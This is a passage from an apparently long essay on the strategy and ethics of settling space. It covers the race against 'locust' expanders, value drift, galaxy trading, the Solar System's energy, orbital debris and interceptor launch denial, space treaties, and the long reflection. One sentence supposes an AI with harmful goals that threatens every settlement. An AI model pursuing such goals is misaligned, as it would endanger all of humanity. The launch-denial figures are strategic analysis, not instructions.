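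Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) examines how large an advantage locusts would have over a civilisation that started next to them and wanted to fill the stars with happy people. Speed alone should not give the locusts much. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times the energy, and going on to 99.99% multiplies that by another 3.3. But Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launches to millions of galaxies would need only hours of the Sun's output, so a careful civilisation could match the locusts' speed and still use almost all its resources for other things. If it sent slower probes, at 99.9% of light speed against a rival's 99.99%, it would reach Andromeda 2,250 years later, and under a finders-keepers rule the rival would own the galaxy. Using more resources might also allow tougher or more numerous probes, which would help more if there were more dust between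 galaxies.

Carlsmith lists other handicaps for people with good values. They may refuse to lie, or have vulnerable humans to protect. They may also spend resources making sure their descendants don't abandon their values, while their rivals don't care whether theirs do. Less reflective groups might move faster even when they make mistakes by their own standards. A reader added that a race to launch probes would put anyone who wanted to think first at a disadvantage.

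Carlsmith's remedy is to stop locust-like groups from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. He calls this scary, because it could require close control over who may reproduce, build weapons or settle space, and that control could become a tyranny or stop people from learning anything new. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control. He grants that a world of locusts might contain conscious beings, since locusts would have to build spaceships and be extremely intelligent, and any sufficiently intelligent agent may be conscious. But he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, and he doesn't want to take the chance.

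The reader who gave an 80% chance of defence-dominance thought that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value, since others could defend what they held. The 20% figure seems too low if locusts can reach unclaimed galaxies first, because defence-dominance would then make them as hard to remove as anyone else.

### Values that drift

Isolated settlements might abandon their founders' values. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so every year, only one in 22,000 would still hold those values after 100,000 years. For half the settlements to keep them for a billion years, the yearly chance would have to be below one in a billion. No human institution has shown anything close to that stability.

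MacAskill answers that past change is a poor guide to the future. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The causes of change in human history include death, imperfect teaching, conquest, natural disasters and new inventions, and advanced technology might end nearly all of them. Once people have discovered everything useful, inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. He also expects people will be able to edit their own beliefs. A zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, and others might do the same under social pressure.

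This is a good reply to the claim that drift is inevitable, though it only shows that a settlement *could* stay the same if its founders wanted it to and made no mistakes. Founders who care little about drift may not try to prevent it. But drift would change how owners used their stars, without returning any stars to the groups that lost the race. So it weakens our ability to predict what the first claims would lead to more than it weakens the claims themselves.

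### Whether trade or moral agreement could repair a bad start

The owners might also converge on better values or sell their claims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines both possibilities and finds trade more promising.

People with different moral views now agree about a great deal, such as the value of health and wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is mainly because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them, someone who cares only about pleasure will want a very different world from someone who cares about satisfying preferences. People also haven't reflected much so far, and their views may move much further apart as they reflect more.

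Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes that cause much of today's disagreement, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this wouldn't be enough to make people agree. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so alien that people who learn it refuse to act on it. If there isn't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which kinds of mind and which experiences produce the most of it.

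Groups can trade even if they have different values. If most people want a pleasant human society and a minority wants as much well-being as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they want. Even if the majority had claimed all the galaxies first, the minority might be able to get them by giving up little in return. Groups could also trade because one prefers stars near home or wants its benefits sooner.

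Trade helps much less when both sides value galaxies in proportion to their number. A group that owns 1% of them then has little to offer for the other 99%, unless there is a use of galaxies that suits both groups. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this kind of preference to become more common as people grow richer and meet their other wants. They see no guarantee that it will be altruistic, since someone might want more galaxies just to own more than a rival. They calculate that billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of the approximately $800 billion they could spend annually without touching their capital.

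The starting distribution also affects the terms of any deal. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik says that compromises inevitably give the powerful more of what they want. If one group has claimed almost everything, the people with the best values may have no share to bargain with. A group that doesn't care about suffering could also extort resources from one that does by threatening to create a lot of it. If it carried out even a few of these threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good elsewhere.

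MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at below 1% of the best possible. After studying these arguments, he estimates it at 5 to 10%. Much of that optimism comes from trade, so trade can make up for part of a bad start, though he evidently doesn't expect it to make up for most of one.

Groups also have a practical reason to trade galaxies before launching their probes. If a group sold a galaxy 100 million light years away after launch, its order to hand the galaxy over would take at least 100 million years to reach the settlers, who would then have to obey it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which might ensure that the settlers obey but would not shorten the delay. Two groups that agree on shares beforehand can send their probes to different places.

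### If one settlement can endanger the rest

Defence-dominance depends on attackers wanting to capture something. Jordan Stone argues that settling other stars could endanger the whole future, because any one settlement might be able to destroy all the others. The best-known candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a patch of space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Mobile habitats and missile defences would be useless against it. The reader who thinks defence-dominance is likely put the chance that someone in our universe could cause vacuum decay at around 40%, based on conversations with the best-informed people that reader knew.

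Suppose that vacuum decay is possible, and that a billion inhabited star systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing it, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one does so in a given century is 63%. To keep that chance down to 1%, each system's chance would have to be one in 100 billion. Rendall's argument that distance protects settlements works well against war and disease, but not against vacuum decay.

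The expansion of the universe limits how far a disaster could spread. One that starts today could never get beyond the affectable universe, and one that starts more than about 150 billion years from now could not leave its own galaxy group. This would do little to protect settlers in the same galaxy as the disaster, or anyone living before that time.

People might also prevent the danger by policing every settlement. The technology MacAskill describes for preserving a constitution could preserve a single prohibition, enforced by an AI in each star system that left everything else open. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought settlers would need competent government across space even if defence were easy, because a settlement that tortured its inhabitants would be as hard to invade as any other. The enforcing AIs would have to travel with the first probes, since any sent later would face settlers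 who already had defences. Whoever launched first would then decide what every later settlement was forbidden to do.

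## Early claims inside the Solar System and the law that governs them

A group that wants to send probes to other stars needs a great deal of energy, and almost all the energy within reach comes from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probes would need six hours of the Sun's output. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so those six hours exceed what Earth receives in a million years. Whoever first builds a large industry in the Solar System may therefore decide who gets the stars. The Solar System is also the only part of the contest for which countries have written laws.

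### Outgrowing everyone else without fighting

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Robots directed by AI could then replace factory workers, so a shortage of labour would no longer limit industry, and output could double every few years or even every few months.

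Growth that fast would soon run into the Earth's limits. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so its energy use could grow 10,000-fold at most. Waste heat would become a problem well before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm it by tens of degrees.

| Energy supply | Multiple of present use | Doublings from today |
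|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on under 2% of the oceans or deserts | 100 | 7 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 10,000 | 13 |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 22 billion | 34 |
| All of the Sun's output | 22 trillion | 44 |

If energy use doubled every year, a country confined to Earth would run out of room in about 13 years, while one that could build in space would have room for 31 more doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Russia grew from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times the size by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and that its remaining territory still makes it powerful. Land in space is empty, so one country or company could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer than before.

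The value of a head start depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose two countries build solar collectors around the Sun at the same growth rate, but one starts a year earlier, and both continue until they are collecting all the sunlight. If the number of collectors doubles every five years, the leader ends up with 53% of the light. If it doubles every year, the leader gets 67%, and if it doubles every month, 99.98%. A one-year lead means little in an ordinary economy but could be overwhelming in one where machines build more machines.

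### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Jordan Stone, who studies space governance, divides the contest into three stages. It begins on Earth, where one group might gain control through superintelligent AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the competition moves to the Sun's energy, which the winner would collect with a swarm of solar panels. If several powers are still competing after that, they race for the galaxy. Stone thinks the contest on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the race for the galaxy.

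The last stage matters so little because whoever owns the Sun could easily win it. If one group uses lasers to send a craft straight to Alpha Centauri while another stays home and builds a swarm, the second group will soon have far more energy and can send faster craft to thousands of stars. It could also block the lasers that the first craft needs for braking, so that the craft would fly past its destination.

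In Stone's model of swarm construction, the leader's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If the leader began with $500 million of equipment, a rival who noticed four years later would need to spend $40 billion to catch up. Because collectors a few millimetres thick are almost invisible edge-on, Stone gives about a 20% chance that a leader could pass off the early work as asteroid mining, though probably not for long. One critic replied that getting from today's research to a self-replicating factory in deep space would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. That seems right about the research, but once several companies are mining asteroids, it would be harder to tell what their solar panels were for.

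Sharing the Sun might not be stable either. An owner can place collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. The others can respond by building closer still, until the collectors overheat. The best engineers might then take most of the light, even if they started late.

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, doubts that the contest for the Sun adds much. He thinks Earth has so much room for growth that, if growth keeps accelerating, the leader there could gain a decisive advantage without going into space. Another critic doubted that a one-year gap would open up, because no power with self-replicating industry would wait a year to start using it. Stone replied that a power trailing on Earth could still overtake the leader by moving into space first, because even a partial swarm would dwarf Earth's economy.

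This disagreement depends on whether one country gains a decisive lead before the Earth's limits start to constrain growth. That could well happen, since a 10,000-fold expansion leaves plenty of time for a small difference in growth rates to produce a large gap. If two countries are still level by then, each would have a strong reason to rush into space, and rules for dividing resources there would matter a great deal. But if one country already has a decisive lead, such rules would restrain it only as far as it chose to obey them.

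### Shutting rivals out

The United States already has a large lead in getting to space. The blog Behind the Black counts 195 American launches in 2025, 168 of them by SpaceX. That was more than the rest of the world combined, and SpaceX carried over 70% of all the payload that reached orbit. In the Forethought podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why the United States could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in use. *Space Launch* (David, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in August 2026 that aims for more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

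Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, distinguish keeping rivals out by taking the best places first from keeping them out by force. Certain orbits provide five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground does, so a leader might fill them with data centres and occupy the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49–73 billion, or 5–7%, to a rival's costs on a project of about $1 trillion. For a rival whose space industry doubles every year, a 7% cost increase is equivalent to starting about five weeks late.

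Force would be much more effective, if it worked. A leading country could put interceptors in orbit and destroy other countries' rockets during launch. An interceptor in low orbit passes over a launch site for only a few minutes, so the country would need many of them to keep a few in range. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. That is similar to the estimated $1.2 trillion cost of Golden Dome, the missile defence system the United States is already pursuing.

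Moorhouse had earlier examined a cruder weapon in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The idea is to fill low orbit with so much debris that no rocket can get through. The average number of fatal collisions per launch is

E = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of the fragments relative to the rocket, and T is the time it spends among them. A rocket on its way to deep space crosses the danger zone in about eight minutes, so today only about one launch in 2 million would fail this way. Suppose that accidental collisions set off a runaway chain reaction. On Moorhouse's pessimistic assumptions, E would rise to 0.25, so 78% of launches would still succeed and each success would cost about 28% more.

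Deliberately scattering millimetre-sized pellets would be much worse. By Moorhouse's formula, 59,000 tonnes of them would bring E to 10, and only one launch in 22,000 would get through. Sending up that much would cost about $59 billion at $1,000 per kilogram. (Moorhouse's own figures for weight and cost are a tenth as large because of a slip in converting kilograms to tonnes.)

Shielding is the best defence, because a shield that stops 99% of the fragments cuts E from 10 to 0.1, so that nine launches in ten succeed. A thin outer sheet shatters each fragment and spreads the impact, and Moorhouse calculates that an aluminium wall 0.66 centimetres thick would stop the remaining debris. Rocket tanks already have walls about half a centimetre thick. If the attacker found a material that didn't shatter, the wall would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick and weigh about 75 tonnes, on a rocket that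 weighs 30 tonnes without fuel. Larger rockets can carry thick shields more easily.

| Method | Effect on rivals | What rivals could do |
|---|---|---|
| Occupying the best orbits and lunar sites | Adds 5–7% to their costs | Use other places |
| Interceptors in orbit | Destroy their rockets during launch | Launch many rockets at once, shoot down, jam or hack the interceptors, blind them with lasers, strike launch sites, threaten war |
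| Debris in low orbit | Blocks most unshielded rockets | Shield rockets, inspect cargoes, sabotage launch sites, launch before the orbit fills up |

Debris would also destroy the leader's own satellites, and the leader would have to keep replacing the debris as air resistance dragged it down. Scattering it from a base on the Moon would avoid interference at the launch site, but Moorhouse estimates that loose dust would take three to six months to settle into low orbit and that most of it would miss.

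Interceptors are the more serious threat, though they have similar weaknesses. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) find in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a missile defence of this kind would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. The owner would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit, and Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Space rockets are easier targets than missiles because they usually burn for longer and leave from known sites. But Stone and colleagues' estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, and a rival could build more.

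Countries are already preparing for such a conflict. On 14 September 2026, the US Air Force secretary said that the United States has weapons in orbit (Salter 2026, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*). Two months earlier, journalists had revealed leaked documents about a Russian and Chinese plan to jam, hack or destroy SpaceX's Starlink satellites. According to The Space Review, one Chinese presentation called Starlink a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could shoot satellites down faster than SpaceX could replace them.

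Stone and colleagues give about a 5% chance that shutting rivals out of space would let the leader dominate everyone else. The leader would have to maintain the blockade and supply its own space industry until that industry outgrew the rest of the world. They give an 85% chance that growth in space would produce a large lead that a well-funded rival could still overcome, and a 10% chance that power in space would mirror power on Earth. These are rough judgements, but the 5% seems reasonable, because a country that saw itself permanently losing access to space would have strong reason to strike back early. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to shut others out but not to use it.

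Moorhouse adds that preventing a blockade would not be enough to prevent a takeover, because a country might collect most of the Solar System's resources by growing faster than others, without blocking anyone else's launches.

### What the law permits

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II provides that outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space, with free access to every part of a celestial body. Under Article VI, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government can't avoid Article II by letting a company make the claim.

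The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining, and lawyers disagree about whether miners may own what they extract. Those who think so compare space to the high seas, which no country owns although fishing crews own their catch. They add that Article I protects the "use" of space, and that other countries raised little objection when the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan kept the rocks and dust their missions brought home. Opponents reply that Article II bars countries from appropriating space "by means of use". They compare space instead to the deep seabed, whose minerals most countries have placed under an international authority. Small samples taken for science are also weak evidence about what companies may sell.

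The United States sided with miners in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, which lets Americans "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" space resources they obtain commercially, in accordance with the country's international obligations. The act covers water and minerals but not living things. Congress also declared that the United States was not asserting sovereignty over any celestial body. Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* explains that you can own the pieces you take off an asteroid but not the asteroid itself. Some critics objected that the United States had acted alone and bypassed the United Nations committee responsible for space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

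The act gives a miner ownership of the ice it has dug up but no right to the ice still in the ground, so a competitor may legally dig right beside it. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, partly fill this gap. More than 60 countries have now signed, agreeing that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation under Article II. They also agree to set up "safety zones", in which a country announces where it is working, and others give notice and coordinate before they come close. The zones should be no larger than the work requires and should end when the work does. Gilbert's *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities under the Artemis Accords* describes them as a key element of the accords. The accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia have not signed them.

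The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", barred anyone from owning resources still in place, and committed its members to set up an international system for mining once mining was about to become feasible. That system was meant to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for poorer countries. American space enthusiasts campaigned against the agreement, and the United States never signed it. France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, leaving 17 members. No country that has launched people into space by itself has joined.

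| Agreement or law | Who accepts it | Owning territory | Owning extracted resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | More than 110 countries | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 17 countries | Forbidden | Left to a future international system |
| US act, 2015 | The United States | No claim made | Allowed |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | More than 60 countries, not legally binding | Forbidden, as in the treaty | Allowed |

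These rules reflect a disagreement about whether space is a global commons, a resource that countries share for everyone's benefit. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* calls it one, but President Trump rejected that description in an executive order in 2020.

### Claiming part of the Moon

In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. In the directive, he called for a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, ready to launch by 2030, and warned that the first country to put a reactor there might declare a "keep-out zone". He then told reporters that one part of the Moon had both ice and sunlight, and that the United States wanted to get there first and "claim that for America".

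Taken literally, this would break the treaty. But the United States could get most of what Duffy described without claiming any land:

| Possible action | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Declare the site American territory | Article II forbids it |
| Land a reactor and run it | Allowed, and the United States would still own the reactor |
| Ask others to coordinate before coming near | The Artemis Accords provide for this, but China has not agreed to them |
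| Forbid others to enter | Conflicts with the right of free access |
| Dig up ice and sell it | Allowed by American law, though its status under the treaty is disputed |
| Stay for 50 years by replacing the reactor | No time limit exists |

A country with a reactor has good reason to ask visitors to keep their distance, because landing rockets throw up dust at high speed and the reactor gives off radiation. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to show "due regard" for each other's activities, and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. So the first country to arrive can't own the site, but later arrivals would have to work around its reactor.

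The sites that countries want are close together. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists a Chinese lander due to launch in 2027 and a joint Indian and Japanese rover, both aimed at about 89 degrees south. Another Chinese lander is due to land between 85 and 89 degrees south by 2029. One degree of latitude on the Moon is about 30 kilometres, so a safety zone with a radius of ten kilometres would cover about a ninth of the ground within one degree of the pole. The accords don't set a maximum size for these zones.

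Nobody has tested how far other countries would respect such a zone. If the United States and China both arrive within a few years, each will want the other to recognise its zone, which gives both a reason to be moderate. A country that arrived a decade before anyone else would not have that reason.

### Applying these rules to larger claims

Rules written for a few landers have strange results when machines can take apart whole planets. If a miner owns whatever it extracts, a company that dismantled Mercury to build solar collectors would own all of Mercury without ever claiming it. A country might similarly be able to take most of the Sun's light with a swarm of collectors. Spacecraft already orbit the Sun and use its light, and no rule limits how many panels one country may put there. Other governments could argue that taking most of the sunlight is appropriation "by means of use", but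 no court has had to decide when use becomes appropriation.

There is also no police force to enforce space law. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that clear law would still help, because other countries would be more likely to stop an illegal grab while they could. The present law works well for that purpose if a country declares ownership, but badly if someone builds faster than everyone else without doing so. A swarm that doubles every few months could grow beyond other countries' power to stop it before lawyers had agreed on how to classify it.

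The law is even less suited to other stars. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty has no distance limit, so no country may appropriate a planet around Alpha Centauri. But the Moon Agreement covers only the Solar System, and the Artemis Accords cover only places within it, such as the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to supervise their companies continuously, which is impossible when an order takes over four years to arrive. If settlers founded their own country, it would not have signed any of these agreements.

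Events on the Moon are limited evidence about what would happen between stars. They show that countries can gain control of a place without claiming to own it, and that countries have so far avoided openly breaking Article II. But countries on the Moon can see each other, retaliate on Earth and send another mission within months. If star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, as many writers on the subject expect, a latecomer there would have none of these options. The law has most influence before launch, while the probes and the people who control them are still within a government's reach.

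Even then, a country could easily escape the Outer Space Treaty. It can leave by giving a year's notice, and a probe travelling at 80% of light speed would take more than five years to reach the nearest star. Many lawyers think Article II now binds every country as customary law, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. But a country that rejected that view could launch its probe while still a member, give notice the next day, and be free of the treaty four years before the probe arrived.

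## Waiting before settlement: the long reflection and its critics

Laws can hold back interstellar probes only if governments want to wait. The best-known reason to wait is the long reflection, a proposed long period in which humanity, once safe, works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Supporters argue that a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it can easily spare the time. Critics reply that the wait might never end and that only an oppressive world government could enforce it.

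### The proposal

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues against a "grand strategy of haste", since the reachable universe shrinks by only about one part in five billion a year. In passages that Robin Hanson quotes on the blog Overcoming Bias, Ord divides the future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then carries out the long reflection, and only afterwards tries to achieve its potential. People would need to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible, though they wouldn't have to agree on every detail. Ord's examples of such steps include genetically improving human biology, so the proposal covers more than space travel.

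*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which William MacAskill describes what people might do before settling the stars. He imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years what is ultimately of value, and compares them to someone thinking before choosing a career. Spending 10,000 years out of a billion is proportionally the same as spending 48 minutes out of an 80,000-hour career. In another interview he suggests a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years", but leaves open whether our situation calls for such a wait. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites Ord's "centuries (or more)" and Wei Dai's thousands or millions of years. These figures seem best read as estimates of how long humanity could wait without losing much, since nobody knows how long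 the reflection would take.

MacAskill wants people to commit to as little as possible during the wait. More knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation seem good on almost any moral view. He thinks it would be reckless to build obedient AI systems and tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI supply arguments while people make the judgements, perhaps handing over decisions to AI gradually. If the reflection ends without agreement, he suggests that different parts of civilisation could pursue different values.

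### What a better aim is worth

A wait makes sense only if people would otherwise use the universe badly. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that they probably would, because only a narrow range of uses would be good. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

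Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any time, all happy and free, with no war and very little animal suffering. Most people would probably place this near the top of the scale. The total view places it close to the bottom, because even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value it could achieve with every reachable galaxy.

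Using every galaxy wouldn't be enough either. If conscious experience is all that matters, a civilisation devoted to art and friendship might waste most of its resources by not using them to run blissful minds. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, filling the universe with blissful minds would be a mistake. Settlers might also give digital minds too few rights or too many. If they treat such minds as property, they could mistreat nearly everyone who ever lives. If they give them equal votes, digital minds would soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster on views that attach special importance to human values.

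Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem by treating the value of the future as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.02, because of the single score of 0.03. With five independent factors and every score equally likely, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03. In this model, a reflection that raised the expected score on each factor from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the expected value of the future about 2.5 times as high.

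The choice of five independent factors is arbitrary and only illustrative, but the conclusion also holds on many views that place a ceiling on value. Suppose good and bad things each have their own ceiling, and a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling for good. If suffering counts the same way, a single star system of misery among 10²² happy ones would remove more than half of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one kind of bounded view that is easy to satisfy, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But on this view, oddly, if a million galaxies of bliss exactly cancelled a million of misery, adding one happy star system would lift the universe from no better than extinction to mostly great.

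Even if a good future is a narrow target, people may still hit it. In its companion essay, Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. If people would aim well at a good future without a formal pause, the pause would achieve less. But engineers could see when an aircraft failed to fly, whereas a civilisation with the wrong values might be content, especially if it could edit its own preferences.

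MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the value of improving the future if humanity survives with the value of making survival more likely. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2% of that value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the value of survival from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the risk completely. These figures measure the potential gains, and MacAskill admits that improving the future is probably harder than reducing risk.

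### The danger of waiting

Galaxies slip away so slowly that a wait of 10,000 years loses only about two parts in a million of the opportunity. The greater danger is that a catastrophe ends or permanently ruins civilisation while everyone is still thinking. If the risk of this is r per year, civilisation gets through a wait of d years with probability e^(−rd), and the earlier formula becomes

U = pqV(1 − d/T)e^(−rd)

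As before, q is the share of the possible value that settlement achieves, V is the value of perfect settlement without delay, and T is about 5.5 billion years. The chance of settlement, p, no longer accounts for the danger during the wait, which now has its own term.

| Length of wait | Lost to receding galaxies | Lost to catastrophe if r is one in a million | Lost if r is one in 10,000 | Lost at a one-in-six risk per century |
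|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 parts in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 300 years | 5 parts in 100 million | 0.03% | 3% | 42% |
| 10,000 years | 2 parts in a million | 1% | 63% | almost everything |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 63% | almost everything | almost everything |

Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters alone at roughly one in a million a year, and the risk from all sources over the next century at one in six. The long reflection is therefore hopeless unless humanity reaches existential security first, as Ord insists it should. To keep the total risk over MacAskill's million years to 1%, humanity would have to get the annual risk below one in 100 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of having done so.

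Ignoring the tiny loss of galaxies, waiting is worthwhile if it raises q by a factor of more than e^(rd). At a risk of one in a million per year, raising q from 10% to 12.5% would justify waiting about 223,000 years. At one in 10,000 per year it would justify about 2,200 years, and at today's one in six per century, about 120. Even an uncertain improvement could justify a long wait. At a risk of one in a million per year, a one in 100 chance of doubling the value of the future would be about enough to justify waiting 10,000 years.

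### Settlement as insurance

The table attributes all the risk to waiting, but settlers would face danger too. If most of the future's value lies beyond the waiting period, r in the formula should be the yearly risk while waiting minus the yearly risk while expanding. If the two risks are equal, the only loss from waiting is the galaxies that move out of reach. If expanding is more dangerous, waiting makes humanity safer.

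People have long disagreed about whether it is more dangerous to settle space quickly or to wait. *Futures* published a 2019 paper whose title calls rapid space settlement necessary for self-preservation, and another titled "Space settlement: What's the Rush?" *The nutshell kings* (2022) cites both.

Gottlieb sets out the case for settlement as insurance. A catastrophe must reach every pocket of humanity to cause extinction, and it is less likely to do so if the pockets are far apart. But an AI with harmful goals would probably threaten every settlement, so spreading out protects only against risks that the settlements don't share. Gottlieb also quotes Schwartz and colleagues, who call settlement one tool among many and say it should not replace efforts to reduce threats on Earth.

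This insurance would take a long time to put in place. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build. The argument doesn't depend on starting now, and Gottlieb allows that it might be better to wait until people are wiser or have better technology. Waiting ten years would therefore give up almost no protection, though waiting 10,000 years might give up a great deal.

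Deudney expects expansion to raise the risk instead. Besides war and asteroid weapons, he worries that it would loosen restraints on dangerous technology and help totalitarian rulers. He shares Torres's fear that settlers would grow apart, and expects expansion to create hazards nobody has yet imagined. Gottlieb finds some of this unconvincing, because people will modify their bodies and develop advanced AI whether or not they leave Earth, and isolated laboratories in space might make some research safer. Asteroid defences spread around the Solar System could also reach more threats, and sooner, than defences on Earth. Both the sign and the size of r are therefore uncertain.

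One compromise is to settle the Solar System during the reflection but stay away from other stars. Gottlieb uses Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together only if messages take no more than about three months one way and an army can arrive within about six. Mars is within these limits, but the nearest star is far outside them. Earth could negotiate with a Martian colony, or even restrain it, if the reflection reached an unwelcome conclusion. But a single disaster could more easily strike both Earth and a colony close enough to govern. Suppose the risk while waiting were one in 10,000 a year, and only distant settlements could remove half of it. Staying inside the Solar System for 10,000 years would then lose 39% of the future's expected value.

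### Hanson's objection

In a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". He starts from the premise that societies normally change through many small local choices that each seem harmless. Because people share expectations and wants, these choices point in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them all would now be very expensive.

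A government that wanted to prevent all irreversible change would therefore have to interfere in ordinary life everywhere, for centuries. Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic requires much less control, because those are exceptional events with identifiable causes. Hanson thinks that coordination strong enough to stop all other irreversible changes could fairly be called "world government".

People living through the wait would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as the ideal way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the reflection might go on forever.

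Permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would never fulfil its potential, so r should include its probability. If the regime had a 1% chance per century of becoming permanent, a planned 10,000-year reflection would have a 63% chance of never finishing. This seems a powerful objection to the longest versions of the proposal, because no human government has lasted nearly that long, and nobody knows how to make one that is both strong enough to prevent change and willing to step aside.

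Ord shares part of the concern, warning that a world government could increase existential risk by becoming totalitarian or locking in bad values. He guesses that a bare minimum of binding international constraints would work better. Such constraints may be enough to stop a few countries from endangering everyone, but they don't seem enough to stop parents from improving their children's genes, one of the steps Ord would like people to think about first.

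Hanson's argument has much less force against a ban that covers only interstellar launches. He accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to think about especially important decisions. Launches need large machines that inspectors could find, and ordinary life could go on changing during the ban. But a single unauthorised launch could defeat the ban's purpose. If there were one chance in 1,000 each year that somebody launched a probe, a ban would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Keeping the 90% chance for 10,000 years would require a yearly chance of about one in 100,000, so a long ban would need much stricter enforcement than a short one.

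### Whether people would think better by waiting

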